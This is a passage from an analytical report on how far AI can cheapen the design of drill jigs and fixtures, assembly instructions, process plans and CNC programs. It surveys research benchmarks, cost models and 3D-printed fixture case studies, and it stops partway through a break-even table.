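The design share seems to fall from simple jigs to stamping dies, although the evidence is a student exercise for the jigs and a vendor's article for the dies. Larger tools and harder steel would both tend to lower it. A designer can specify a harder steel quickly, but the toolroom has to pay for the steel and then cut it. ZetarMold estimates that better steel can add 25 to 90% to a mould quote. If design was 15% of the original price and its cost didn't change, its share would fall to between 8 and 12%. Extra cavities have a similar effect, because the designer can largely copy the first one while the toolroom has to machine each of them.

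Intricate shapes, by contrast, take longer to design as well as to make. ABIS Mould allows more than 200 hours of engineering for a complex mould, at least five times as many as for a simple one. According to ZetarMold, the hours of electrical discharge machining, which uses sparks to erode details that are hard to cut, rise by a similar ratio, from 40 for a simple part to more than 200 for an intricate medical housing. If the other costs grew at the same rate, design's share would stay about the same. Precision may also require more fitting and trials, but none of these vendors gives figures that separate its effect from that of complexity.

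A difficult customer can also raise the share of time spent on engineering. The Fabricator describes a typical case in which a customer insists that a die shop make a part in six stages. The shop spends days trying before the customer agrees to redesign the part with larger bends, as the shop had recommended at the start. By then, engineering has taken 65% of the time for designing and building the die. AI might prove sooner that the customer's plan won't work, but the customer would still have to accept that.

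### Engineering labour in the toolroom's bill

Some engineering labour is counted as fabrication. Fraunhofer IWU's *Tool and Mold Making* includes planning, mould design and programming in the toolmaking process, along with machining and tryout. aPriori's *Tooling for Hard Tooled Sheet Metal*, the manual for a cost-estimating program, lists design, rework and tryout separately but counts CNC programming hours as machining labour.

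Counting programming and planning as engineering could raise the ceiling for dies considerably. If they made up a fifth of the 30 to 50% that ABIS Mould attributes to machining, the engineering share would rise by 6 to 10 percentage points, to between 11 and 25%. The one-fifth is an assumption, because the vendor doesn't break down its machining figure. The remaining machine time and metal get cheaper only if the shop finds a cheaper way to make the tool.

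The cost of programming may not appear separately in the price of a job. Davis explains that some shops charge for it as a one-time fee, while others treat it as overhead and spread it across everything they make. In a shop that charges a fee, cheap AI programming lowers the fixed cost of a new job and therefore its break-even run length. A shop that treats it as overhead would pass the saving on as slightly lower prices for all its parts, including those it still makes the old way.

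## Can AI design the fixtures?

There seems to be no published test in which a language model designed a fixture, a toolroom built it and a novice used it on real parts. Language models can draw simple hardware, and the best now pass most of the industrial tasks in a benchmark that includes a fixture design. The AI-planned fixtures that have been used on a workbench came from specialised planning software and held parts for robots.

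### From a drawing to a fixture

The designer first chooses the surfaces to locate the part from. For the flat casting with four holes, the best choice is usually the edges used to dimension the holes on the drawing. If the designer uses a different edge, any variation between the two edges shifts the holes.

A loose part can move in six independent ways, because it can slide along three axes and turn about each of them. The 3-2-1 rule removes all six freedoms with six points of contact. Three supports under the largest face stop the part from sinking or tipping. Two pins along a long side stop it from sliding that way and from twisting on its supports. One pin at the end stops the last slide. A fourth support under a rough, rigid casting usually does harm, because the casting rests on only three of them and may rest on a different three each time. (Jones's advice to use four feet applies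 to the jig itself, whose feet the toolmaker planes flat.)

A computer can check such a layout with a little algebra. Let pᵢ be the position of contact i and nᵢ the direction in which it pushes on the part. A small movement of the part consists of a slide v and a turn ω, and it leaves the part touching contact i without pressing into it only if

nᵢ · (v + ω × pᵢ) = 0

Six contacts give six equations. The layout locates the part if the only solution is no movement (v = 0 and ω = 0). If the designer put one side pin directly above the other, the part could still twist, and the equations would have a second solution.

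The algebra doesn't show whether a layout is accurate. If the two side pins are 50 mm apart and a 0.1 mm chip gets under one of them, a hole 200 mm along from the other pin moves by 0.4 mm. With the pins 200 mm apart, the hole moves by 0.1 mm.

The clamps hold the part against the locators. Suppose the cutter pushes the part away from its pins with a force of 500 newtons, and friction at the clamp and at the supports can each resist a fifth of the clamping force. The clamp must then press with at least 1,250 newtons, and a cautious designer would double that to 2,500. At that force, a clamp midway between two supports 100 mm apart bends an aluminium plate 50 mm wide and 6 mm thick by about 0.8 mm. When the plate is unclamped after drilling, it springs back and its holes are out of line. Moving the clamp directly over a support removes nearly all of the bending.

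Such bending raises scrap rates and material costs, according to *Numerical shape and topology optimization of regions supporting the boundary conditions* (2025). For flexible parts, designers often follow the N-2-1 rule, which places more than three supports under the main face.

The designer then checks that the drill can reach every hole without hitting a clamp, that chips can fall out and that the worker's fingers fit. Finally, the designer has to pick standard pins, bushings and clamps, size the base and draw it all with tolerances the toolmaker can work to.

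### What a novice adds

A fixture for novices needs a few more features, because they can't make up for a mediocre one the way a machinist can, by tapping the part down, feeling whether it has seated and judging how hard to tighten the clamp.

A part should fit into its fixture in only one way, as Jones advised. A rectangular plate fits a plain rectangular recess in four ways, with either face up and either end first. Software could try a computer model of the part in all four positions to check that the designer has blocked the three wrong ones. A completely symmetrical blank needs no such protection in its first operation, because all four positions are equally good.

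The novice should also have nothing to adjust. A lever clamp that snaps shut at a fixed position needs no judgement, though the designer may have to add a spring to allow for castings that vary in thickness. Finally, the novice should be able to see that the part is in place, for example through openings cut beside the pins.

None of this appears on the drawing of the part, so someone has to specify it. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which advises chip designers on using AI agents, recommends writing specifications as pass/fail criteria, because agents interpret conditions literally and any ambiguity leads to rework. For a fixture, "easy to load" would become something like "the part enters in one position only, and the worker needs no spanner".

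### What older software could do

Computer-aided fixture design is decades old. *A review and analysis of current computer-aided fixture design approaches* (Boyle, Rong and Brown, 2011) covers four phases. Setup planning determines which surfaces to machine each time the part goes into a fixture. Fixture planning determines where the locators and clamps touch the part, unit design provides the hardware for those contacts, and verification checks the result.

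Kang, Rong and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Computer‐aided fixture design verification* that computers could already automate the middle of this process, generating configurations for one-off fixtures and for modular ones built from reusable pieces. Their method checked whether a design constrained the part, achieved the tolerance, kept the part stable and left room for access.

Much of the later research improved the positions of the contacts. *Convex Relaxation for Optimal Fixture Layout Design* (2022) selects locating points from a list of candidates so that a flexible part deforms as little as possible. *Optimization of fixture locating layout design using comprehensive optimized machine learning* (Chalak Qazani, Parvaz and Pedrammehr, 2022) applies machine learning to the same problem, and *SmartFixture* (Wang, Lutz and colleagues) applies reinforcement learning, in which software improves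 by trial and error. Someone has to prepare a model of the part and the forces on it before this kind of search can start, and an engineer still has to turn the resulting positions into a fixture.

Most older programs covered only one or two of the phases, and the detailed hardware got the least attention. Many also relied on rules or past cases that an expert had to enter first. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes the same weakness in engineering software generally. Rule-based systems need specialists to build and maintain them, and these specialists are usually not the engineers who use the systems. A changed data format can also break a scripted process. A firm that designs hundreds of similar fixtures can justify that effort, but a shop with a few short jobs can't. Language models might help the small shop more, because they can work from ordinary drawings and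 notes.

### What language models have managed

Language models' ability to draw parts has improved quickly. In *From text to design* (2025), Schüpbach, San Miguel and colleagues asked older models for a box, a corner plate, a U-shaped profile and a toy car. GPT-4 Turbo, working from a plan it wrote first, got 26 of 60 attempts right. In a separate trial, the team used the system to set up the design of an aircraft bracket, shaped the bracket with optimisation software, and printed it in stainless steel.

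*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested seven models on 97 descriptions of plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. The best four scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1 and produced a valid solid 99% of the time. These shapes make up much of a simple fixture, but the task was easier than it sounds because the models only filled in a form with dimensions and hole positions, and an ordinary program built the shape. The instructions for revising a part also included adding rounded corners if it had none. This is usually harmless on a bracket, but in the corner of a fixture's recess it could keep a sharp-edged part from seating.

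A fixture is an assembly, so its pieces also have to fit each other and the part it holds. *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had a language model first list the parts and the connections between them, such as a shaft that shares an axis with a bore. Conventional software then built the assembly and checked that each declared hole or face existed and that no parts overlapped by mistake. On 120 assemblies described in text, 89% of the results ran without errors and 87.5% kept the intended structure. When Claude 4.8 wrote code on its own, 85% ran without errors but less than 1% kept the intended structure.

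That last figure probably exaggerates the gap. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, kept the structure in 39% of cases without the special software. The judge was also a language model reading the code, and when a second AI judge compared pictures of the assemblies, it scored AssemCAD no higher overall than Qwen3.7-Max. The system's "production-ready" label also doesn't cover tolerances, materials or manufacturing methods, which a toolmaker would need before cutting metal.

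*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying et al., 2026) contains the closest test of fixture design. It gives AI agents 406 tasks from simulated companies, and in one of them a mechanical design manager wants two different clamp-and-locate fixtures for a part. The agent gets a 3D model of the part, the cutting load, a friction coefficient and limits on the fixture's size. It must deliver geometry that an engineer can edit or rebuild, supporting calculations, annotated views and a technical note, and it must leave room for inspection. The files leave unclear whether two of the part's holes may serve as locators. The answer is judged against 18 criteria, and even a good one is only a recommendation for further engineering review.

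OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met every required criterion on 81% of the 48 industrial tasks, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 15% for the older GPT-5.2. Wei and colleagues don't give a separate score for the fixture, and many of the industrial tasks came from project managers and other office staff. Another AI model graded the work, and nobody built any of the designs.

Across all the kinds of work in the benchmark, Astra missed at least one critical requirement on 21% of tasks and Opus 5.5 on 41%. Missing a critical requirement makes the work essentially unusable. In a fixture, the mistake might be a clamp in the path of the drill.

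Agents can also run the software engineers use to check designs. At GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components, Pradas Gómez and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 prepare the loads for a strength analysis and rerun it. They changed the file format, the units and some names, and added a correction factor of 1.04 to one set of forces. Two of these would have caused errors without any warning in an ordinary script. The agent handled all four changes correctly in all ten runs, and a company expert checked the results. A similar agent could calculate how far a part bends under its clamps.

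Ten successes in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time. Showing 90% would take 29 straight successes, and 99% would take 299. Before the agent got that far, the team moved to larger models to fix some errors and had to write down steps that experienced engineers carried out from habit but that the company's documents left out. A small toolroom may have no such documents, and its foreman may never have written down much of what the agent needs to know.

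In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), an agent used three professional design programs to take a satellite-navigation antenna to a manufacturing-ready circuit board. The engineer only supplied the specification, decided on trade-offs and reviewed the design. Circuit boards suit this approach because standard software can check a layout against the manufacturer's rules. Fixture designers have no equally complete set of rules.

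### Fixtures that went into use

The best physical test is *Fabrica* (2025), a robot assembly system by Tian, Jacob and colleagues. It takes computer models of the parts, plans how two robot arms will assemble them and designs a tray to hold them. Each part sits in a cavity of its own shape, turned so the gripper can pick it up at the right angle. The software designed the trays for seven assemblies of five to nine parts in 0.9 to 4 seconds each, after a few minutes of other planning.

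On real robots, 80% of the assembly steps succeeded without help. Almost no complete assemblies did, but 81% succeeded when a person was allowed to step in once. Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to problems such as small parts slipping in the grippers and errors building up from step to step, and don't mention the trays as a cause. A similar tray could also help a novice, because every part would be the right way round and any part left in the tray would show that the worker had missed a step. But a tray is much easier to design than a drill jig, because it needs no clamps and doesn't have to resist a cutting tool.

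*Planning a Shared Modular Fixture Layout Across Robotic Disassembly Stages* (Pan, Kiyokawa and Harada, 2026) describes fixture-design software that takes real forces into account. The software chose the positions and sizes of three vacuum supports that held an electric screwdriver or a shaver while a robot took it apart. It had to find one layout that worked at every stage, so that nobody needed to adjust the supports as the product changed shape. In hardware tests, the average safety margin over the working loads was 67% for the screwdriver and 82% for the shaver.

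An engineer still had to supply the order of disassembly, the expected loads and the product's shape at each stage, and someone aligned the robot's tools by hand. Neither system used a language model to design its fixture. The two systems show that software can plan a working fixture quickly once people have narrowed the problem to one type of hardware and described it in full.

### What a design costs after checking

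Running the model is probably the cheapest part of the job. In OfficeTown, each agent could produce at most about 262,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, that output would cost about $13. If the agent also reread 100,000 tokens on each of its 48 turns, at an assumed $5 per million, the total would be about $37. A budget of $50 per design would leave some money for simulation. At ABIS Mould's engineering rates of $75 to $150 an hour, $50 would pay for 20 to 40 minutes of an engineer's time.

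The engineer's checking time costs more. Suppose a fixture takes an engineer ten hours to design at $100 an hour, or $1,000 in all. Let c be the cost of checking an AI design, p the chance that the design is good and r the cost of putting right a bad one. The expected cost is then

$50 + c + (1 − p) × r

The table uses OfficeTown's industrial pass rates for p, which is a guess at the rates for fixtures, and assumes that the engineer catches every bad design. The last column, k, is the factor by which the design cost falls.

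| Case | Checking | Expected cost of bad designs | Total | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good, nobody checks | $0 | $0 | $50 | 20 |
| Always good, two hours of checking | $200 | $0 | $250 | 4 |
| 81% good, bad designs take three hours to repair | $200 | $56 | $306 | 3.3 |
| 81% good, engineer starts again after a bad one | $200 | $187 | $437 | 2.3 |
| 50% good, engineer starts again after a bad one | $200 | $500 | $750 | 1.3 |

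A k of between 2 and 4 therefore seems a reasonable guess for a simple fixture today, which is already useful. At a k of 2.3, the drill jig from the textbook problem would break even at 38 parts instead of 54, compared with 26 if its design were free. Shorter checks and fewer bad designs would lower the break-even point further, but a cheaper model would hardly change it.

Automatic checks could help with both. A program can test whether a layout locates the part, whether the part bends too much and whether the drill hits a clamp, much as Kang and colleagues proposed in 2002. An agent could then discard layouts that fail and try again for another $50. But the program won't detect every fault, such as real castings that differ from the drawing or a clamp that closes where a novice will rest a thumb.

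The engineer may also check less carefully over time. Pradas Gómez and colleagues noticed this in themselves. They were more tempted to accept an agent's answer once a second agent had approved it, and they found themselves reading the conclusion before the steps behind it. They suggest planting deliberate errors to keep engineers alert, as airports do with baggage screeners, but haven't tested the idea. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* likewise tells designers not to accept an agent's "pass" without checking it.

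Building a cheap jig may be as good a way as any to check its design. The drill jig costs $250 to design and $219 to make. If the model and the checking cost the same shares of the design price as in the table, an AI design with an 81% chance of being good costs about $109 on average with an engineer's check. If the shop instead skips the check, builds the jig and starts again whenever it fails, the expected cost of design and wasted jigs is about $100. This assumes that any fault shows up on the first part and hurts nobody. A few hours of checking cost little compared with a $38,000 stamping die.

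## Can AI write the process plan and the work instructions?

Even with a well-designed fixture, someone has to write the process plan and the work instructions. AI systems can now draft both for simple products, usually in less than an hour. They do best where software can check the result by simulation, as in machining. We know almost nothing about how well a novice would work from the drafts, because the published tests rely on simulations, robot timings and AI judges.

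### From a CAD model to an assembly order

A CAD model (the computer model of a product) shows the finished product but not how to put it together. There are 3.6 million orders in which to add ten parts, but most of them won't work, for instance because the lid would go on before the contents. Planning software can avoid searching through most of these orders by starting from the finished product and taking it apart. If the parts are rigid, each one can go in along the same path it came out, so reversing a workable order of removal gives a workable order of assembly.

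A small gearbox might have a housing, a gear inside it and a lid with four screws. The lid blocks the gear and the screws block the lid, so the screws must come out first, then the lid, then the gear. To assemble the gearbox, the worker reverses this order, starting with the housing, adding the gear and the lid, and driving the screws last. The software can find this order from the shapes of the parts alone.

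*End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (Von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge, 2026) describes a planner of this kind, built on simulation code from Tian and colleagues, the team behind the Fabrica robot system. The planner accepts a removal only if the part comes out without hitting the others when the simulator pushes it, and any tool the part needs can reach it. The remaining parts must also not fall apart under gravity in at least one resting position, with the worker holding no more than two parts.

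Several removals usually pass, so the planner ranks them by how easy the step would be for a person. It gives each step a cost:

C = w₁ × turn + w₂ × direction + w₃ × distance + w₄ × blocked + w₅ × held

The turn term is 0 if the product stays as it is and 1 if the worker has to turn it upside down. Direction is 0 for a part that goes straight down, 1 for one that goes in from the side and 2 for one from below. Distance grows with the number of parts between this step and the nearest one already dealt with. The last two terms count the directions in which the part cannot move and the parts that would fall if nobody held them. At each stage the planner keeps the four partial orders with the lowest scores and extends each by one removal. It then picks the lowest-scoring complete order it has found.

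The team first set the weights by hand. With those weights, holding one loose part counts about as much as three separate quarter turns of the product.

The method can't handle snap-fits, because the simulator treats every part as rigid and a snap-fit has to bend. This gap matters for novice work, because a joint that clicks shut needs no tool and little skill.

### What the 35% saving measures

Von Arx and colleagues compared their planner with a simpler one that always removes the outermost part first. On 136 products of 5 to 30 parts, the new planner cut simulated assembly time by 35%, and it was faster on 120 of them. The test started with 200 products, but at least one planner failed on the other 64, mostly because the simulator found no stable position to start from. An engineer would have to plan most of those by hand.

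No public dataset links assembly orders to the time people take, so the team estimated the time for a robot arm on a base that travels around the product. The robot takes 21 seconds to turn the product upside down, while a person can flip a small product in a second or two. This difference matters because most of the saving comes from turning the product less. Turning takes up 28% of the simpler planner's total time, and the new planner cuts it to 6% of that total. If turning took no time, the average saving would be only 10 to 12%, and even that would come from moving the base less, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a bench.

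The simpler planner is also a weak baseline, because its orders were not significantly faster than random ones. The official manual for an IKEA step stool provides a human-made plan for comparison. It permits several orders, which would take the robot between 84 and 147 seconds. The planner's order took 106 seconds, about 25% longer than the fastest.

For the 35% result, the team also tuned the weights to the robot's timing, which raised the weight on turning from 0.67 to 51.1 while the weight on holding parts stayed at 1. Holding parts adds nothing to the robot's time, but a novice who has to steady two loose pieces while driving a screw may well drop one. The slower plan from the original hand-set weights, which saved 24%, is probably better for novices because it left the worker holding an average of 0.16 parts per step, less than half as many as any other method in the test.

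### From the order to a manual

The software then turns each step into a page of the manual. It draws the product from whichever of four angles shows the movement best, highlights the new part and marks its path with dots. A language model that can read images writes the instruction, and small boxes show the worker when to turn the product or pick up a tool.

The model chooses a tool from pictures of each candidate applied to the part. It was right for 88.6% of 158 parts from four IKEA products. The only options were a screwdriver, a hex key and no tool, and always answering "no tool" would have scored 65%. At this accuracy, a 20-step manual would contain two or three wrong tool choices. The more serious mistake is leaving out a tool the worker needs, which happened for about 3 of the 56 parts that needed one.

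The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also checked the manuals it had helped write for 127 items, such as which part to add and from which direction. It found 77. When given a short note on how to interpret the layout, it found 104, so a one-page guide at the front might help human readers too. Removing the written instructions lowered the count from 77 to 44, and removing the dotted path lowered it to 38. Choosing the best camera angle made no difference.

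The judge only decided whether the information was on the page and didn't have to follow the instructions. One person tested the manuals by building a puzzle-like product three times, first without a manual, then with the simpler planner's manual and finally with the new planner's. The second build took about 50% longer than the third, but von Arx and colleagues acknowledge that practice alone could explain the difference.

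A firm that wants to employ novices needs to know how many of them would build the product correctly, and how fast. The robot's time doesn't account for tight fits, heavy parts or parts that are awkward to grip. MTM tables would give a more realistic estimate, but using them requires a list of hand motions, and nobody has yet found a way to derive one from the path of a part. MTM times also assume a practised worker, so they would be a poor guide to a novice's speed in the first week.

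The planner may be more useful when it fails, because it can then suggest a change to the design. In one product, two plates fell off before the rod that should hold them was in place, and the software suggested adding a small lip to a neighbouring part. A change like that would spare the novice from holding the plates. But nobody has tested whether the suggestions work.

### Keeping the language model away from the order

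*Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to word the instructions. The software lists the parts and rules such as "the bracket goes on before the motor". A fixed algorithm picks a part that the rules allow next, crosses it off the list and repeats. If two parts could go next, it marks the choice for a person to review. If the rules are circular, it reports that no order can satisfy them all.

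The language model receives one step at a time, along with the names, quantities, materials and tightening torques of the parts involved, and writes one sentence. Its instructions forbid adding facts that aren't in the data. Automatic checks then flag possible problems, and the software will not export the manual until a person has cleared every flag.

The only test was one run on a six-part motor assembly that comes with the software. The algorithm sorted the parts using ordering rules already included with the assembly, so the run didn't show that it can plan from a new CAD model. The software can't yet read from a CAD file how parts fit together. A planner like the one from von Arx and colleagues could in principle supply the missing rules.

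The finished manual correctly specified four bolts and a torque of 2.5 newton metres. It also included a warning to disconnect the power before fitting the motor bracket, because a checking rule had matched the word "motor" in the bracket's name. This false warning was still in the exported manual after the flags had been cleared, so compulsory review evidently doesn't catch everything. Novices who see enough pointless warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

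Someone also has to supply the facts about the assembly. *Automatic Creation of Assembly Instructions by Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Herbort, Green and Hinrichsen, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, with 16 combinations of prompts and data for one pneumatic assembly, and scored the results on criteria such as whether an inexperienced employee could complete the job. The best instructions scored 3.3 out of 4. A parts list organised by assembly raised the average score by 0.5 points and a list of the tool for each component raised it by 0.3, while a better prompt raised it by only 0.1.

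*An Approach to Automated Instruction Generation with Grounding Using LLMs and RAG* (Holvoet, van Bekkum and de Vries, 2025) describes a similar experience at the research organisation TNO with instructions for a small robot kit. The team had to enter the steps, tools and warnings into a database by hand. Their small model, which is now very dated, also kept adding made-up steps after the real ones. Newer models are probably better at stopping, but no model can reliably supply a torque value that nobody has recorded.

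### Operations, tools and speeds

The plan for a machined part must specify which sides to cut from, which operations to use and in what order, and the tool and speed for each. On a computer-controlled mill, the usual order is to cut the reference faces, then cut away most of the waste, finish the surfaces, make the holes and remove the burrs.

Speeds are easy to calculate but also easy to get wrong. If v is the recommended cutting speed in feet per minute and D the drill's diameter in inches, the machine should turn at

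n = 12v / (πD)

revolutions per minute. For a common alloy steel called 4140, one reference gives 90 feet per minute, which means 1,375 revolutions per minute for a quarter-inch drill.

In *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing Process Planning*, Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025) asked several older models for such numbers. One small model gave 25 to 35 feet per minute for this steel, which would make drilling take about three times as long. Another gave 50 to 300. Both gave 90 once they had access to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that software had extracted from machining documents.

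On multiple-choice questions about machining numbers, GPT-4o scored 67% without the graph. The smallest model rose from 37% without the graph to 58% with it, which is still far too low for a shop to rely on. GPT-4o also wrote the questions from the same documents, so the test mostly measured how well the models could look things up.

### Machine programs

Even a correct list of operations can produce a bad part. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a system on about 50,000 computer-generated machining jobs to predict both the operations and the path of the cutter. It got the whole sequence right for 83% of the test parts. When the team stopped giving the path generator data on how much metal earlier cuts had removed, the sequences stayed almost as accurate, but the score for removing the right metal fell from 0.90 to 0.31.

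On 800 records from real machines, the full system left 18% of the waste metal in place, compared with 4% on the computer-generated parts. The scoring used a grid of 4 mm blocks, much too coarse to show whether a part would pass inspection.

*MillBill* (2026) describes a more accurate system in which conventional software handles the geometry. The software identifies the holes and pockets, chooses the sides to cut from and proposes a standard plan. A language model may then change the operations, tools and speeds. The software calculates the cutter's path, simulates the cut and returns any errors to the model, which has up to three attempts. A part takes 16 minutes on average.

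In simulation on 100 parts, an average of 97.4% of each part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. The same software reached 97.0% without the language model, so the language model added very little. GPT-6 Astra reached 94.3% when it wrote its own programs on a budget of $2 per part, with no feedback from the simulator. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 83.0% under the same conditions.

These figures measure the share of a part's surface that is in tolerance, not the share of parts that are good. A part with 97.4% of its surface in tolerance is still scrap if the rest includes a hole in the wrong place. The simulation also ignores cutter bending and does not check screw threads.

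The biggest omission for novice work is clamping. *MillBill* picks the sides to cut from by what the cutters can reach, without considering how to hold the part. It used 430 set-ups for the 100 parts, an average of 4.3 each. Every set-up is another chance for a novice to load the part wrongly, and it may need its own fixture. If every set-up needed a fixture that cost $219 to make, like the drill jig, a plan with four set-ups would need $876 of toolmaking, compared with $438 for a plan with two. Even if the program costs little to write, the plan could therefore raise the fixed cost unless the planner also counts the fixtures.

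Programs also depend on which tools a shop owns. In Wong (2026), *How Natural Language Input Might Change DfAM and CNC*, the head of Toolpath, a company that sells automated programming, says its software needs this information before it can judge whether the shop can make a part. He hopes customers will soon be able to supply it by showing the AI pictures of their tools. A technology chief at the 3D-printing firm Materialise adds that users still need to know enough to ask the right questions.

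### What is left after checking

Few of these developers expect a shop to use the drafts unchecked. Von Arx and colleagues want a competent person to review every manual, and Herbort and colleagues expected that an employee would need to refine each one. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim review the wider field in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* and propose a four-part structure whose parts include human oversight and verification.

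With AI, people still have to prepare the data, check the draft and rewrite the bad steps. Suppose a manual has 20 steps and an engineer takes 30 minutes to write each one by hand, for a total of 600 minutes. Suppose that with AI, preparing the data takes 60 minutes and checking each step takes five. The AI judge found 39% of the checklist items missing from the manuals, or 18% once it could read them properly. The table uses these two percentages as guesses at the share of steps that need rewriting.

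| Draft | Preparing | Checking | Rewriting | Total | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 min | 100 min | 0 min | 160 min | 73% |
| 18% of steps rewritten | 60 min | 100 min | 108 min | 268 min | 55% |
| 39% of steps rewritten | 60 min | 100 min | 234 min | 394 min | 34% |
| 18% rewritten, engineer builds the product to check | 60 min | 300 min | 108 min | 468 min | 22% |

The last row matters because an engineer who writes instructions by hand often builds the product along the way and notices what is awkward. An engineer who only reads a draft at a desk finishes sooner but misses these problems. If building the product raises the checking time to 15 minutes a step, most of the saving disappears.

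Azumuta sells software that drafts instructions from a video. Its *We Just Compressed Days of Work Into Minutes. Here's How* (2026) claims a 90% time saving, which in this example would leave three minutes a step for filming, checking and correcting.

No independent study seems to have measured how long people take to write instructions with and without AI. The closest evidence is a case study of machining plans by Guo and colleagues, which Hoang and colleagues summarise. Software that reused old plans for similar parts cut the planning time for one shaft by 70 to 81%, from 50–80 minutes to about 15. The method needs old plans for similar parts, so a shop taking on a new kind of work would save less time.

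A saving of 55% would be useful for the drill jig. Adapting the jig for a novice cost an assumed $100, mostly for instructions, and the lower wage repaid this after 267 parts. If the adaptation cost $45, the lower wage would repay it after 120 parts.

Machine programs are cheaper to check, because a simulator finds many of the errors. Davis's two-hour program for a punch press cost $150. If a programmer could check an AI's version in half an hour, the cost would fall to about $40, including $2 for the model. If one program in five also had to be rewritten from scratch, the average cost would be about $70. The half hour is a guess, and the checker has to be able to tell a safe cut from a dangerous one. A shop that employs only novices would have to hire someone from outside to do this.

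## Can the tooling be made more cheaply as well as designed more cheaply?

Making the drill jig accounts for $219 of its $469 cost, and free design leaves that part untouched. Suppose fabrication makes up a share f of the fixed cost and gets m times cheaper, while design, with share d, gets k times cheaper. Then

new N* = old N* × [1 − d(1 − 1/k) − f(1 − 1/m)]

Firms have cut the cost of making small, lightly loaded fixtures and simple plastic moulds by half or more, mostly by changing the material and the process. Software contributed more to the savings for moulds than for fixtures.

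### What the toolroom charges for

The $144 for toolmaking in the drill-jig problem combines several costs. *Make Tooling Fixtures Faster and Cheaper*, a brochure from the 3D printer maker Stratasys, attributes the cost of a machined fixture to material, programming the machine, watching it run and assembling the pieces. It adds that an order may wait a week or more in the queue. There seems to be no independent breakdown with percentages.

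Programming is the easiest of these to automate, and AI systems already do it for many parts. Machine time depends on how much metal has to come off and how large a cutter fits. A pocket with 6 mm corner radii can be cut with a 12 mm cutter, while 2 mm radii need a 4 mm cutter, which is much slower. Software can save machine time by using larger corner radii wherever the part allows it, and it can save metal by sizing the jig to fit standard plate. Hand fitting is harder to reduce because somebody still has to press in the bushings, remove burrs and adjust the pins until a sample casting seats properly.

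Waiting for a jig can cost more than the jig itself, although this cost doesn't appear on the bill. If the shop drills 50 castings a month and waits five weeks for the toolroom, it makes about 58 of them the old way and loses $505 in savings. Getting the design a week earlier is worth about $100. AI can shorten the time spent on drawings and quotations, but the order still has to wait for a free milling machine.

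### Printing the fixture

A 3D printer builds a fixture from layers of plastic. Its software works out the print path automatically, so the shop has to do almost no programming, and the printer can run unattended overnight.

Independent cost comparisons are rare. *A 3D Printed Toolbox for Opto-Mechanical Components* (2016) describes a printed mount that holds a mirror at an adjustable angle and costs €12 to €13 in plastic and small hardware. A basic commercial mount costs €35, and an advanced one costs about €150. Printing takes a few hours, while delivery of a commercial mount takes two to seven days in Europe or the United States and as long as six months in Colombia. The plastic mount can replace only low-end products, and the itemised costs don't include labour.

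Companies report similar savings on production fixtures. *JJ Churchill moves to 3D printing for fixtures*, a news item from the British trade body ADS, reports that an aerospace supplier got a printed fixture in three days instead of two weeks, at half the cost. In Stratasys' *Saving time and money by 3D printing jigs and fixtures*, a customer says a machine shop quoted $1,500 for a fixture that he printed with less than $200 of materials. His figure covers only materials, but even with three hours of labour at $100 an hour, the printed fixture would cost nearly $500, a third of the quote.

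One case shows the saving from printing separately from the saving from a better design. MfgRobots' *Optimizing Fixtures and Tooling for Additive Manufacturing*, whose figures appear to come from a printer vendor, describes a firm that needed 12 aluminium fixtures a year. Each cost over $3,000 and took four to six weeks to arrive. The same design printed in solid plastic cost $190 and took 19 hours. A version redesigned for printing cost $76 and took 11 hours.

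Changing the process produced 96% of the total saving of about $2,924, and changing the design produced the rest. The redesign still cut the printed cost by 60%, but whether it was worth doing depends on the price of engineering labour. At $100 an hour, the $114 it saved would pay for only 68 minutes of an engineer's time. If all 12 fixtures were the same, the redesign could take almost 14 hours and still pay for itself within the year. Cheap AI design would make this kind of improvement worthwhile for one-off fixtures too.

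Aluminium is roughly 35 times as stiff as ABS, a common printing plastic. A plate's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness, so an ABS plate has to be about 3.3 times as thick as an aluminium one to bend as little under the same load. ABS also creeps under a clamp left tight for weeks, and it softens at around 100°C. A printed drill jig still needs hardened steel bushings, because a drill would soon enlarge a bare plastic guide hole.

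Printed fixtures can still survive repeated loads. *Density-Based Topology-Optimized 3D-Printed Fixtures for Cyclic Mechanical Testing of Lattice Structures* (2025) used them successfully in a laboratory, but this proof of concept is little evidence of how they would hold up over years in a workshop. According to Stratasys, a printed jig for assembling car-door seals weighs 28 pounds instead of 150 and saves four seconds a cycle, or about 278 hours a year at the plant's 250,000 cycles. The company doesn't report how long the jig lasted.

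A second Stratasys case is closer to redesign for novices. Technicians at an electronics firm used to spend 60 seconds taping over parts of each circuit board before coating it. Plastic is well suited to light work like this, and a printed carrier that masks the same areas cut the time to five seconds, without anyone having to judge where to put the tape.

Printing also lowers the cost of changing a product. When the product changes, modifying its measuring fixture can cost about as much as making a new one, according to MoldMaking Technology's *3D Printing Machine Training*. With a printed fixture, the shop edits the file and prints a new one.

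Printing doesn't always save money. The cast-iron jigs in Jones's manual need a pattern for the foundry. *Using a Model Created Using a 3D Printer* found that, for a simple shape, a printed pattern cost practically the same as a wooden one. Dimensions were within 1% of the design, which could mean an error of 2 mm on a 200 mm jig, so a toolmaker would still have to machine the locating surfaces.

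The table assumes that printing halves the drill jig's $219 fabrication cost without changing the $8.75 saving per part. "AI design" means the design cost is divided by 2.3, as estimated earlier.

| Case | Break-even run length | With $400 for trials and qualification |
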